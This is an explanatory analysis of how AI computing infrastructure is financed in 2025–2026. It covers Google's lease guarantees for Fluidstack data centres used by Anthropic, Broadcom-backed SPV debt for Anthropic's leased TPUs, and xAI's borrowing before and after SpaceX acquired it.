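Oracle's landlords could borrow because Oracle had an investment-grade rating. Fluidstack is a much younger and smaller company, yet developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres that Fluidstack will rent and Anthropic will use. Google helped make Fluidstack acceptable to lenders by promising to support its leases if Fluidstack stops paying.

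Three of the developers, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, began as bitcoin miners. Mining uses a lot of electricity, so they already had experience with sites that have large power connections, which AI companies now struggle to find.

### The five sites

Epoch AI lists the capacity and debt of each site. Capacity here means the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other loads.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
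|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy, Texas | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc, Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
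| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.183 billion | $10.6 million |

Documents from the companies and their lawyers mostly agree with these figures. TeraWulf reported more than 200 megawatts in the first two buildings at Lake Mariner, and TeraWulf (2025) added a third building of 160 megawatts a few days later. For Barber Lake, Davis Polk's *Cipher Compute $1.733 billion notes offerings and data center expansion* confirms two sales of notes, for $1.4 billion and $333 million. For Abernathy, Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack* puts Google's support at $1.3 billion, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the debt. White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026) confirms the $5.7 billion for Meridian Arc, which investors oversubscribed more than three times.

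At Abernathy and Meridian Arc, Fluidstack is both the tenant and a part-owner of the landlord, so the landlord might be slow to pursue it for unpaid rent. The Abernathy agreement therefore requires Fluidstack to enforce the lease as if landlord and tenant were unrelated, and gives Google a live view of the account that receives the payments.

### Who does what at Lake Mariner

Lake Mariner is the best documented of the five sites because TeraWulf published a form of its agreement with Google in its *Form 8-K* (2025). A TeraWulf subsidiary, Akela Data, leases each building to Fluidstack for ten years from its completion, and Fluidstack can extend the lease twice, by five years each time. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the equipment. Investors finance the chips separately, with support from the chip designer Broadcom.

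Another TeraWulf subsidiary, WULF Compute, sold $3.2 billion of notes in October 2025 to pay for construction. The notes carry 7.75 per cent interest and fall due in 2030. TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of the buildings. It originally estimated their cost at $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, or $3.0 billion to $3.8 billion for 378 megawatts. If that estimate holds, the notes could cover most or all of it.

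TeraWulf's own finances add little support to this promise. 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026) reports that the company's total revenue was about $45 million in the second quarter of 2026. Interest on the notes alone is $62 million a quarter.

The rent should change this once the buildings are open. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack* puts the rent for the first ten years at $6.7 billion, and TeraWulf expected to keep 85 per cent of the rent from the first two buildings after running costs. If the third building does as well, the site will have about $570 million a year for its lenders and owners. Repaying $3.2 billion over ten years at 7.75 per cent would take about $470 million a year. The debt service coverage ratio would then be 1.2, close to the ratio at Hyperion, where the tenant is Meta.

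### What Google has to do after a default

Google's guarantee for each building takes effect when that building's lease begins. It applies if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay rent. Google then has 30 days to check the facts and respond. Its options depend on how old the lease is and how much equipment is in the building.

| When Fluidstack defaults | What Google does |
|---|---|
| Before the lease begins | Nothing |
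| In the first six years, with equipment that can draw at least half of the planned power | It must take over the lease and pay the rent |
| In the first six years, with less equipment | It either takes over the lease or pays a termination fee |
| After six years | It either takes over the lease or pays a termination fee |

If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google may also pay the rent and postpone its choice. TeraWulf's subsidiary must then pursue Fluidstack for the money and pass on whatever it recovers.

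Google pays the termination fee into an account agreed with the lenders. The agreement caps the fee at an amount that depends on the date, but TeraWulf left the schedule of caps out of the published version. The announced total for Lake Mariner is $3.2 billion, which equals the principal of the notes and is a little under half of the ten years' rent. The guarantee is therefore large enough to protect the lenders, but TeraWulf's shareholders would lose most of their expected profit if Google paid the fee and nobody else rented the site.

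The cap does not apply if Google takes over the lease, because Google then owes the rent as it falls due. However, the agreement lets Google end the lease early, on terms that TeraWulf also left out. Lenders' protection after a takeover depends heavily on what Google would have to pay to end the lease.

Google secured easier terms at Abernathy six weeks later, according to the agreement in TeraWulf's annual report. After a default there, Google and the landlord have 90 days to agree on a new tenant before Google has to choose. If Google takes over the lease, it pays a modified rent, and for the 90-day search it owes the lower of the normal rent and a discounted rent. Lenders therefore can't count on Google to replace Fluidstack's rent in full.

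### Why lenders still asked for 7.75 per cent

The interest rate was high for debt backed by Google, but not because demand was weak. Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reports more than $10 billion of orders. Moody's rated the notes Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, both two notches below investment grade. Hyperion's bonds, sold in the same week, paid 6.58 per cent, even though they run until 2049 and longer debt usually pays a higher rate.

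Epoch AI suggests that lenders were charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. This is plausible because Meta bears most of the construction risk at Hyperion, whereas Google owes nothing on a Lake Mariner building until the building's lease begins. If construction failed, the lenders would have TeraWulf's promise, a half-built site and some rights to TeraWulf shares that Google had pledged to them. Those rights would probably be worth little, since the failure would also lower TeraWulf's share price.

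Lenders also face a refinancing in 2030. The remaining six years or so of rent would then come to about $3.4 billion after running costs. If TeraWulf had repaid no principal by then, that would barely cover the principal and leave too little for interest. TeraWulf will therefore have to pay down some of the debt early, or find a new lender who expects Fluidstack to extend its leases. According to White & Case, bonds of this kind often require the issuer to spend half of its surplus cash on offers to buy them back, which would help reduce the debt. After the refinancing, Google could be obliged to take over the leases only during the first two years or so.

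Some of the cost probably came from unfamiliarity. A month later, Cipher's notes for Barber Lake paid 7.125 per cent, with Google supporting the same tenant. By December 2026, the yield on TeraWulf's first project bond, presumably the Lake Mariner notes, had fallen to about 7 per cent, according to the company's finance chief. Meta's borrowing costs had risen by then, so the fall suggests investors had become less worried about this project. Its buildings were due to be finished by the end of the year, which would bring Google's guarantee into force.

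### What Google gets in return

In return for its guarantees, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The Lake Mariner warrants cover about 73.5 million TeraWulf shares, or roughly 14 per cent of the company. Google can buy the first 41 million for one cent each, and press reports describe the rest as penny warrants too. At TeraWulf's share price of $11.70 on 4 November 2026, the shares were worth about $860 million, more than a quarter of the amount Google had guaranteed. For $1.4 billion of support at Barber Lake, Google received rights to about 24 million Cipher shares, or 5.4 per cent of the company, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. The developers' other shareholders bear the cost of the warrants, because their stakes shrink.

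If Google pays the termination fee at Lake Mariner, it also receives a share of the landlord equal to the fee divided by the total cost of developing the site. In a hypothetical case where the site cost $2 billion and Google paid $1.6 billion, Google would own 80 per cent of the landlord, and its payment would have cleared most or all of the debt. Google would in effect have bought most of a data centre at cost, which is a reasonable outcome if it can use the space but a poor one if nobody wants it. At Abernathy, Google may decline the shares.

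Google also earns money when Anthropic uses its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Those chips need a finished building with power, so the guarantee supports Google's sales as well as earning it shares.

The right to take over the lease may become the most valuable part of the arrangement for Google. Rent at Lake Mariner averages about $1.8 million a year per megawatt, compared with about $2.4 million on TeraWulf's 2026 lease in Kentucky. Part of the difference reflects annual increases over a longer lease, but if Fluidstack defaults while space is still scarce, Google could take over the space at below-market rent. In a slump, though, Google might have to pay for space it doesn't need.

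Besides Google, unnamed providers of equipment for the site would also have a claim. Their separate agreements with TeraWulf let them cover Fluidstack's missed payments and, in some circumstances, take over its leases.

### The Kentucky leases

In July 2026 Anthropic signed 20-year leases directly with TeraWulf, rather than through Fluidstack, for a 401-megawatt campus on the site of a former aluminium smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. The leases should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion. A filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha shows that TeraWulf had arranged a one-year bridge loan of $500 million for the project in March, but it needed far more to build the campus. On 4 November TeraWulf announced that Google would support Anthropic's rent payments.

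*Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the form of agreement that TeraWulf filed with the US securities regulator for Kentucky. During the first six years of its guarantee, Google must keep backing a lease if the TPUs (Google's own chips) installed there can use at least 50 per cent of the electricity set aside for Anthropic. The Lake Mariner rule counts any equipment. If Anthropic filled most of a Kentucky building with another company's chips, the lenders' protection would presumably be weaker, so the landlord and its lenders have a reason to prefer TPUs.

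Google took a fee from both Anthropic and TeraWulf this time, instead of shares. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that TeraWulf will sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds and add about $1 billion of equity. That comes to about $15 million per megawatt, well above TeraWulf's 2025 estimate for Lake Mariner. Higher building costs may also explain why River Bend and Meridian Arc have much more debt per megawatt than the other three sites.

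The 20-year leases make a larger debt easier to repay. At an assumed interest rate of 8 per cent, repaying $5 billion over 20 years would take about $510 million a year, while the rent averages $950 million. If running costs take 15 per cent of the rent, as TeraWulf expected at Lake Mariner, the coverage ratio is about 1.6. It would be lower in the early years if the rent rises over time.

Google's guarantee covers a shorter period than the leases do. It starts once the last data hall is running, probably in the first half of 2028, although Anthropic should begin paying for the first halls in late 2027. It ends when Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects to happen in 2028. If TeraWulf is right, the guarantee will last less than a year. It therefore mainly protects lenders against the risk that Anthropic doesn't get that rating. Blackstone,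 which has lent against Anthropic's chip leases, has told investors that Anthropic may not get a rating at that level immediately after it goes public.

TeraWulf's finance chief said that Google's support had improved the terms offered to the company and would help it obtain cheaper long-term debt, according to 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026). TeraWulf's shares fell 6.6 per cent on the day of the announcement. Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*, linked the fall to worries about who pays for these projects before any tenant moves in. But Cipher's shares fell 18 per cent the same day, so TeraWulf's fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the guarantee itself.

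### Supplier finance or control

Brinsa argues that such guarantees look less like insurance and more like ownership when AI revenue arrives late. Google already owns part of Anthropic, supplies many of its chips and competes with it in AI models. If Anthropic or Fluidstack ran short of cash, Google could also end up holding the leases on the buildings where Anthropic's models run.

Epoch AI describes the same arrangements as vendor-supported financing, in which a supplier uses its credit to help customers buy more of its products. The published terms fit this description as long as everyone pays, because they give Google no vote at Anthropic and no right to the space before a default. A landlord can usually evict a tenant that stops paying, so Google's takeover right mainly affects who gets the space next.

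Google also seems reluctant to guarantee more than it has to. Quartz reports that Google limited its backing to the minimum that lenders required for another Anthropic campus in Texas, which was financed in July 2026 with a $14 billion bridge loan. If Google's main aim were to collect claims on Anthropic's capacity, it would have had reason to offer more. Google still expected to receive about 20 per cent of the project, a large share in return for a limited guarantee.

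The argument about control is strongest at the Fluidstack sites. At Lake Mariner, Google's rights depend on whether Fluidstack pays, so Anthropic could pay every bill and still lose its place there if Fluidstack became insolvent. If Google took over the lease, it would have to offer Fluidstack customers with contracts for at least 200 megawatts a reasonable rent for up to 12 months. After that, Google could decide who used the building. It would have a commercial reason to keep a paying customer that runs Google's chips, but Anthropic would be negotiating with a competitor and would have little time to find hundreds of megawatts elsewhere.

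Anthropic can end Google's role in Kentucky by earning a good enough credit rating. The Lake Mariner agreement has no such provision, and a better rating for Anthropic would not remove Google's right to take over Fluidstack's leases.

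## Anthropic's leased chips and Broadcom's guarantee

Google's guarantees help finance the buildings at the Fluidstack sites, but not the chips inside them. In June 2026 an SPV borrowed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helped design the chips, promised to support $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such support. Investors therefore priced Anthropic's credit with and without Broadcom's support at the same time, against the same chips and lease.

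In October Broadcom supported a second deal, worth $63 billion. Reuters had already reported, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), that Broadcom would lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly.

### The three sets of notes

On 8 June an "investor partner" took over the agreements to buy the racks and lease them to the customer, according to the quarterly report Broadcom filed that month. The investment firm Apollo led the financing with Blackstone, and Apollo's subsidiary Atlas SP Partners set up the SPV (Quartz, 2026). Apollo (2026) announced the deal as the first on a new platform, AI XPV. The platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom's custom chips and networking equipment through 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI.

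| | A1 notes | A2 notes | B notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $6 billion | $24 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Interest | 1 point above Treasuries | 5.75% | 8.5% |
| Broadcom's support | yes | yes | no |
| Order of repayment | before B | before B | after A1 and A2 |

Banks bought the A1 notes. InforCapital reports that the buyers of the A2 notes included Athene, an insurer owned by Apollo, and puts the A notes in the middle of the investment-grade range. The rating agency KBRA rates Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, so many insurers probably couldn't have bought the notes in large amounts without Broadcom's support. Apollo and Blackstone sold about half of the total debt to other investors.

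Reports differ on what investors paid for the B notes. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports full face value, while The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, reports 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, depending on how much they bought. If the SPV repays the notes in equal instalments over five years, that discount would raise the yield from 8.5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Both rates look low beside CoreWeave's loans from the same spring. The A2 notes paid slightly less than the 5.9 per cent fixed rate on CoreWeave's March loan, which relied on a contract with Meta and carried the extra risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver. The B notes paid roughly as much as CoreWeave's May loan, which was made against contracts with two customers below investment grade. The May lenders had first claim on the collateral and a guarantee from CoreWeave. Investors in the B notes had neither, and Anthropic did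 not show them its accounts before its IPO, so they seem to have thought fairly well of its credit to accept a similar rate.

The SPV also raised some equity. The companies announced a total of $35 billion, only $0.5 billion more than the debt. If that total includes the equity, the owners' stake was very small, though the companies may have rounded up. By comparison, CoreWeave had to pay at least a tenth of the equipment's cost itself, even with Meta as its customer.

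With equal annual repayments, servicing the notes would cost about $8 billion a year once all the racks are running, and Anthropic's rent has to cover at least that. When Anthropic announced its building plans in November 2025, $8 billion was nearly a year's revenue. By May 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, according to Epoch AI, and rent of $8 billion would have taken about a sixth of it. But investors put together much of the debt for Anthropic's chips and buildings in early 2026, before revenue jumped, so they were relying largely on future growth.

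### Paying out the money in stages

The lenders pay out the money as the racks arrive. Epoch AI describes about 16 payments, with around $24 billion due to go out by summer 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) calls this "committed, certain capital across a multi-year draw schedule". The lenders never have much money at stake without racks as collateral, so they avoid most of the construction risk that lenders to the buildings accept. If a building opens late, its racks would presumably arrive late too, and the SPV would borrow later.

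Some investors turned the deal down because of the staged payments, according to The Paypers. Investors must keep the money they have promised available until it is drawn, and that money earns less in the meantime. Suppose a fund commits $100 million to the A2 notes, waits eight months on average for the SPV to draw it, and earns 4 per cent while it waits. The fund gives up about $1.2 million compared with lending the money at once, which reduces its return by roughly 0.4 percentage points a year over the life of the notes.

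Investors can trade the notes once the SPV has drawn on them. Benzinga (2026) reported in July that about $15 billion would be available to trade by early 2027.

### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

The published accounts of the support agreement suggest the following order of events.

1. Anthropic misses its lease payments for a period that the contract sets.
2. Broadcom either takes over the lease or has the racks sold.
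3. After a sale, the SPV uses the proceeds to repay the A1 and A2 notes.
4. Broadcom pays whatever the holders of those notes are still owed, up to its limit.
5. The holders of the B notes receive any sale proceeds left over once the A notes are repaid in full.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the SPV still owes $20 billion on the A notes and $4 billion on the B notes, and Broadcom chooses a sale. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

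| The racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A holders receive in total | B holders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion | nothing |
| $12 billion | $8 billion | $20 billion | nothing |
| $22 billion | nothing | $20 billion | $2 billion |

In the middle case, the racks sell for $12 billion, $8 billion less than the A holders are owed. Broadcom pays them the difference. The B holders lose everything, because they receive money from the sale only if the racks sell for more than $20 billion.

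With level repayments, the SPV's debt would fall to $24 billion about 20 months after the last racks were running. If the racks cost about $35 billion new, $20 billion would be 57 per cent of that price and $12 billion would be 34 per cent. The eBay prices that Cao and colleagues collected for Nvidia chips are a poor guide to the resale value of these racks, because far more buyers can use Nvidia's chips. Bank of America's analysts warned that Broadcom's custom chips have no mature resale market, according to Longport's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom*.

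Google would be the most obvious buyer, because it designs TPUs and uses them in its own data centres. If Anthropic failed, Fluidstack would probably struggle to pay its rent, and Google could take over Fluidstack's leases under its guarantees. Google would then have good reason to want the racks already installed in those buildings, but if it were the only serious bidder, the seller couldn't expect a high price.

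The B holders would do much better if Broadcom took over the lease instead. Broadcom would then owe the rent, which presumably covers the payments on all three sets of notes. But it would do so only if it could use the racks or rent them to someone else on good enough terms, and in that market the racks would probably sell well anyway. Broadcom would be more likely to choose a sale in a slump, when the B holders would lose the most from one.

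Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of A notes. Its guarantee may still cover all the A notes outstanding at any one time. Broadcom's exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays its rent, so the SPV will probably have repaid some of the early notes before it draws the last of the money, and the amount outstanding would then never reach $30 billion.

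### What the support was worth

The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 notes, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. With level repayments over five years, the extra interest would total about $1.75 billion.

Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper bound on what Broadcom's support was worth to investors. The B notes are also junior, so their holders would charge more than the A holders even if Broadcom had backed neither set of notes.

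A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose Treasuries yield 4.25 per cent, so the B notes pay 4.25 points more, and suppose investors set the spread in proportion to the share of their money they would lose in a default. In the example above, where the racks sell for $12 billion, the B holders lose everything and the A holders would lose 40 per cent without Broadcom's support. Unsupported A notes would then need a spread of about 1.7 points, for a rate of 5.95 per cent, so the support would save only 0.2 points, or about $50 million a year on the A2 notes. If the racks sold for $5 billion, the A holders would lose 75 per cent without the support, which would then save 1.7 points, or about $400 million a year.

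These figures probably understate the value of the support, because they leave out the extra return that investors want for bearing uncertainty and that insurers want for holding lower-rated notes.

The calculation also assumes that investors would have bought unsupported notes. They accepted 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion of debt that depended on Anthropic and its chips, but that is little guide to what they would have charged for $34.5 billion. Being able to borrow so much at once may therefore have mattered more to Anthropic than the annual saving.

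The terms of the unsupported debt moved in Anthropic's favour while the deal was being negotiated. Semafor reported that the supported debt would pay 4.75 to 5 per cent, close to Broadcom's own borrowing costs, and that the unsupported debt would pay 8.75 to 9 per cent. In the end, the supported A2 notes paid at least 0.75 points more than Semafor had reported, and the unsupported B notes at least 0.25 points less. The gap between them shrank from about 4 points to 2.75, or to a little over 3 if the B notes sold at a discount. Investors seem to have been more worried about buying $24 billion of a new kind of debt, and less worried about Anthropic, than the early figures implied.

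### Why Broadcom agreed and what it risks

Broadcom benefits mainly by selling the chips. SiliconANGLE reports that Broadcom's finance chief said the support helps "the leading AI labs" to "bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and their upfront costs. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that investing in these customers made economic sense for the company.

Suppose Anthropic had a 4 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and that after a default Broadcom had to cover 40 per cent of the A notes. With level repayments, Broadcom's expected payments would total about $1.3 billion over five years. A gross margin of only 20 per cent on racks worth $34.5 billion would earn it $6.9 billion. These percentages are illustrative. Broadcom's company-wide gross margin was 69 per cent in the quarter to May 2026, but its margin is lower on chips than on software and probably lower still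 on complete racks. On these assumptions, the guarantee is worthwhile for Broadcom as long as Anthropic would not have bought the chips without it.

An average does not show the worst case, in which Anthropic's default would probably coincide with a fall in demand for AI chips. Broadcom would then have to pay under the guarantee while losing orders from Anthropic and perhaps from other customers. Broadcom estimated that its five largest end customers supplied about 45 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to May. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in that quarter, so paying the full $29 billion would have taken a little over eight months of cash flow. Such a payment would strain a company of Broadcom's size but probably not bankrupt it.

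S&P called the support a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*, which relays a report by The Information. That article also estimated that financing all 20 gigawatts could involve guarantees on chip purchases of $700 billion. If Broadcom supported the same share of the debt each time, its guarantees would total roughly $600 billion over the life of the platform. They would not all be outstanding at once, but a third of that would equal nearly five years of Broadcom's operating cash flow at its early 2026 rate.

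Bank of America's credit analysts cut their recommendation to investors on Broadcom's bonds to neutral, which did not change Broadcom's credit rating. They pointed out that the chips lacked a resale market and that the platform depended mainly on one tenant, Anthropic. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short period, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*.

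Semafor compared the arrangement to parents co-signing a lease, and to the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, which guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When losses mounted and the rating agencies downgraded the insurers, every bond they had insured lost its rating too. Broadcom is in a much stronger position than they were, because it has a large business outside guarantees and has guaranteed far less. But all its guarantees so far depend on Anthropic, so claims on them would come at the same time, as mortgage defaults did in 2008. A downgrade of Broadcom would also hurt holders of the A notes, even if Anthropic kept paying.

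### The $63 billion deal of October

Broadcom started work on a much larger deal within weeks. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* that the company was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion. Broadcom was still arranging the package on 2 October, according to The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026). It announced the final version on 26 October in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), and Apollo was not among the lenders.

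| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced total | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt, with Broadcom's support | $30 billion | about $42 billion to $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt, without support | $4.5 billion | about $18 billion to $19.5 billion |
| Share of debt without support | 13% | about 30% |
| Lead lenders | Apollo and Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone |
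| First deliveries | mid-2026 | 2027 |

The ranges reflect different press reports. A Reuters story carried by KSL puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, which leaves $19.5 billion of the announced total. 董 (2026), in *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, cites Wall Street Journal figures of about $42 billion and $18 billion, which add up to $3 billion less than that total.

The deal nearly failed. 董 reports that some of the banks considered withdrawing in the last few weeks because interest rates had risen and the banks thought they were being paid too little for the risk. Tan spent the final weekend negotiating with them and agreed to a higher interest rate and stronger protection against losses.

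The new SPV has financing commitments but has probably borrowed little or nothing so far, since the chips will not arrive until 2027. Blackstone is the only provider of what the announcement calls the "committed portion" of the junior debt, a phrase that implies the rest had no committed lender at the time. 董 puts Blackstone's share at $9 billion, about half of the junior debt, so the SPV may still have had to find the other $9 billion or so.

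The companies did not announce an interest rate. Investors will get a better idea of the rate when the banks sell part of their loans as investment-grade bonds. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of these bonds, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027. The bonds would mature in about five years and be repaid gradually. The banks have promised a maximum rate on the loans. If market yields rise above it before the sale, the banks will have to sell at a loss or keep the debt.

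Broadcom also disclosed that if Anthropic defaults, it will pay the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding lease amount and whatever the racks sell for. If, hypothetically, Anthropic still owed $50 billion on the lease and the racks sold for $20 billion, the guaranteed amount would be $36.25 billion and Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion. The senior debt is 67 to 69 per cent of the announced total, so the guarantee should cover it with a small margin if the debt falls in step with the lease. Broadcom considers a payment unlikely.

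Broadcom supports a smaller share of the debt than in June, and lenders have taken on at least twice as much exposure to Anthropic without that support, even if only Blackstone's $9 billion is certain. This suggests growing confidence in Anthropic's credit, but Blackstone is not entirely independent. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Blackstone held about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, which gives it a second reason to want Anthropic to have enough chips.

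The banks were reluctant less because of Anthropic than because many were still trying to sell earlier AI loans, which left less room for a new one. They asked for more money even though they were lending the senior part with Broadcom's support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Apollo had not finished selling the June notes, although an Apollo spokesperson said it had. As with Meta's bonds for El Paso, the borrower had a strong guarantor but was still affected by the amount of similar debt already in the market.

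### Broadcom's loans to Anthropic

Broadcom has also agreed to lend up to $42 billion to Anthropic itself, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried on 1 October, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The amount is close to that of the banks' senior loans, but the two arrangements are separate. The banks lend to the SPV, and Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults. Under the direct loan, Broadcom provides cash to Anthropic while Anthropic is still paying its bills.

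Anthropic expects to pay more than $125.2 billion to lease Broadcom's chips, according to 董. If Anthropic spent all of Broadcom's loan on rent, the loan would cover about a third of the total. Google has promised Anthropic another $20 billion.

Critics call this circular financing because Broadcom sells the chips, guarantees the debt that pays for them and lends money to the customer that rents them. The criticism applies only partly to the SPVs, because outside lenders put up the money and would not have done so if they expected Anthropic to fail. It applies better to the direct loan, because Broadcom's own cash could go to Anthropic, then to the SPV as rent, and then to the lenders who paid for Broadcom's chips.

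| Broadcom's commitment | Maximum amount | When Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the June notes | $29 billion | after a default, if the racks sell for too little |
| Support for the October loans | about $42 billion to $43.5 billion | after a default, if the racks sell for too little |
| Loan to Anthropic | $42 billion | when Anthropic borrows |

The three maximums add up to about $114 billion, or 2.7 years of Broadcom's operating cash flow at its early 2026 rate. Broadcom is unlikely to owe all of it at once, because the June support will be shrinking by the time the October racks arrive. Its cash flow should also grow, as Tan expects AI revenue to double to $115 billion over the next year and then double again. But much of that revenue would have to come from the labs Broadcom is helping to finance.

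The loan also weakens one of Broadcom's protections. Broadcom's guarantees shrink as Anthropic pays rent, but when Anthropic borrows the rent from Broadcom, the loan adds back some or all of the exposure that the payment removed. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reports that Anthropic warned of potential conflicts of interest in its filing. One could arise if Anthropic wanted to switch to another company's chips, because it would owe Broadcom a large debt.

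In the short run, the loan helps lenders to the SPVs by giving Anthropic another source of money for the rent. But it also makes on-time rent a less reliable sign of Anthropic's financial health. If Anthropic ran short of its own cash and the loan's terms still let it borrow, it could pay on time for months with Broadcom's money while the racks that secure the lenders' debt lost value.

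## xAI's chip leases and SpaceX's credit

Unlike Anthropic, which used Broadcom's credit while remaining a separate company, xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok AI models, became part of a stronger company. In 2025 xAI paid about 12 per cent to borrow in its own name. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold bonds at 5.35 to 6.65 per cent four months later. SpaceX also rents out computing capacity, and Anthropic is reportedly its largest customer.

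### What xAI paid on its own

xAI borrowed $5 billion in June 2025. It sold $3 billion of secured notes due in 2030 at 12.5 per cent, according to Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*, and took out $2 billion of secured loans. The floating-rate debt cost 7 percentage points over the benchmark, or about 11 per cent at the time, as The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* reports. CoreWeave sold unsecured notes a few weeks later at about 10 per cent including fees, so investors charged xAI more even though it offered collateral.

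xAI was spending cash very quickly. 9fin, a news service for the debt markets, cites projections that xAI would burn $13 billion in 2025, which means the new debt would have lasted less than five months. Morgan Stanley, which arranged the debt, said investors had ordered more than was on offer, while Reuters' *Musk’s xAI raises $5 billion each in fresh debt and equity* (2025) had earlier found demand tepid. Both may be right, because 9fin reports that the bank improved the terms to complete the sale. xAI also accepted a limit on its secured debt and rules that made it harder to move assets out of its lenders' reach.

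xAI had already taken on about $12.5 billion of debt when it merged with the social network X, which had borrowed the money for Musk's takeover in 2022. Interest on the combined $17.5 billion came to about $1.8 billion a year, or a little over 10 per cent.

### The Valor vehicle

The limit on xAI's secured debt gave it a reason to lease its next chips instead of owning them. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by the SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, planned an SPV that would buy Nvidia chips for xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis and lease them to xAI for five years. The planned funding was about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt, according to The Edge Singapore. Nvidia would contribute up to $2 billion, and xAI could buy the chips when the lease ended, according to *Musk's xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025).

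Verdict reported that the lenders' collateral was the chips, not xAI's other assets. Nvidia owns part of the SPV, so it would share the first losses if xAI stopped paying. Unlike Broadcom, which paid nothing at the start of its June deal with Anthropic, Nvidia pays upfront and can lose only what it invested.

Valor bought the chips in stages. One of its funds bought $5.4 billion of equipment with $3.5 billion of financing led by Apollo, according to tED Magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. If all of that financing was debt, it covered about 65 per cent of the cost. That is close to the 60 per cent limit for weaker customers in CoreWeave's 2024 loan, so the lenders seem to have treated xAI much like a weaker customer.

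JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* reports that SpaceX has since guaranteed the lease payments, which total about $20.2 billion according to Space War. This gave lenders who had relied on xAI's rent and the resale value of the chips a much stronger guarantor.

The leases also appear as debt in SpaceX's accounts. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells an asset and rents it back. If the seller keeps control of the asset, accounting rules treat the sale as a loan. SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that this rule applied to the Valor leases, and SpaceX recorded about $9 billion of debt. That debt and a $20 billion bank loan make up nearly all of the $29.1 billion of long-term debt SpaceX reported at the end of March 2026.

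### What changed when SpaceX bought xAI

SpaceX replaced the old debt of X and xAI with cheaper debt of its own. It first took a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term money. Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan* names five large banks among the lenders. The interest rate was 4.58 per cent, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*.

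SpaceX did not yet have a public credit rating when it took the loan. The banks may have charged little partly because they hoped to earn fees from its IPO.

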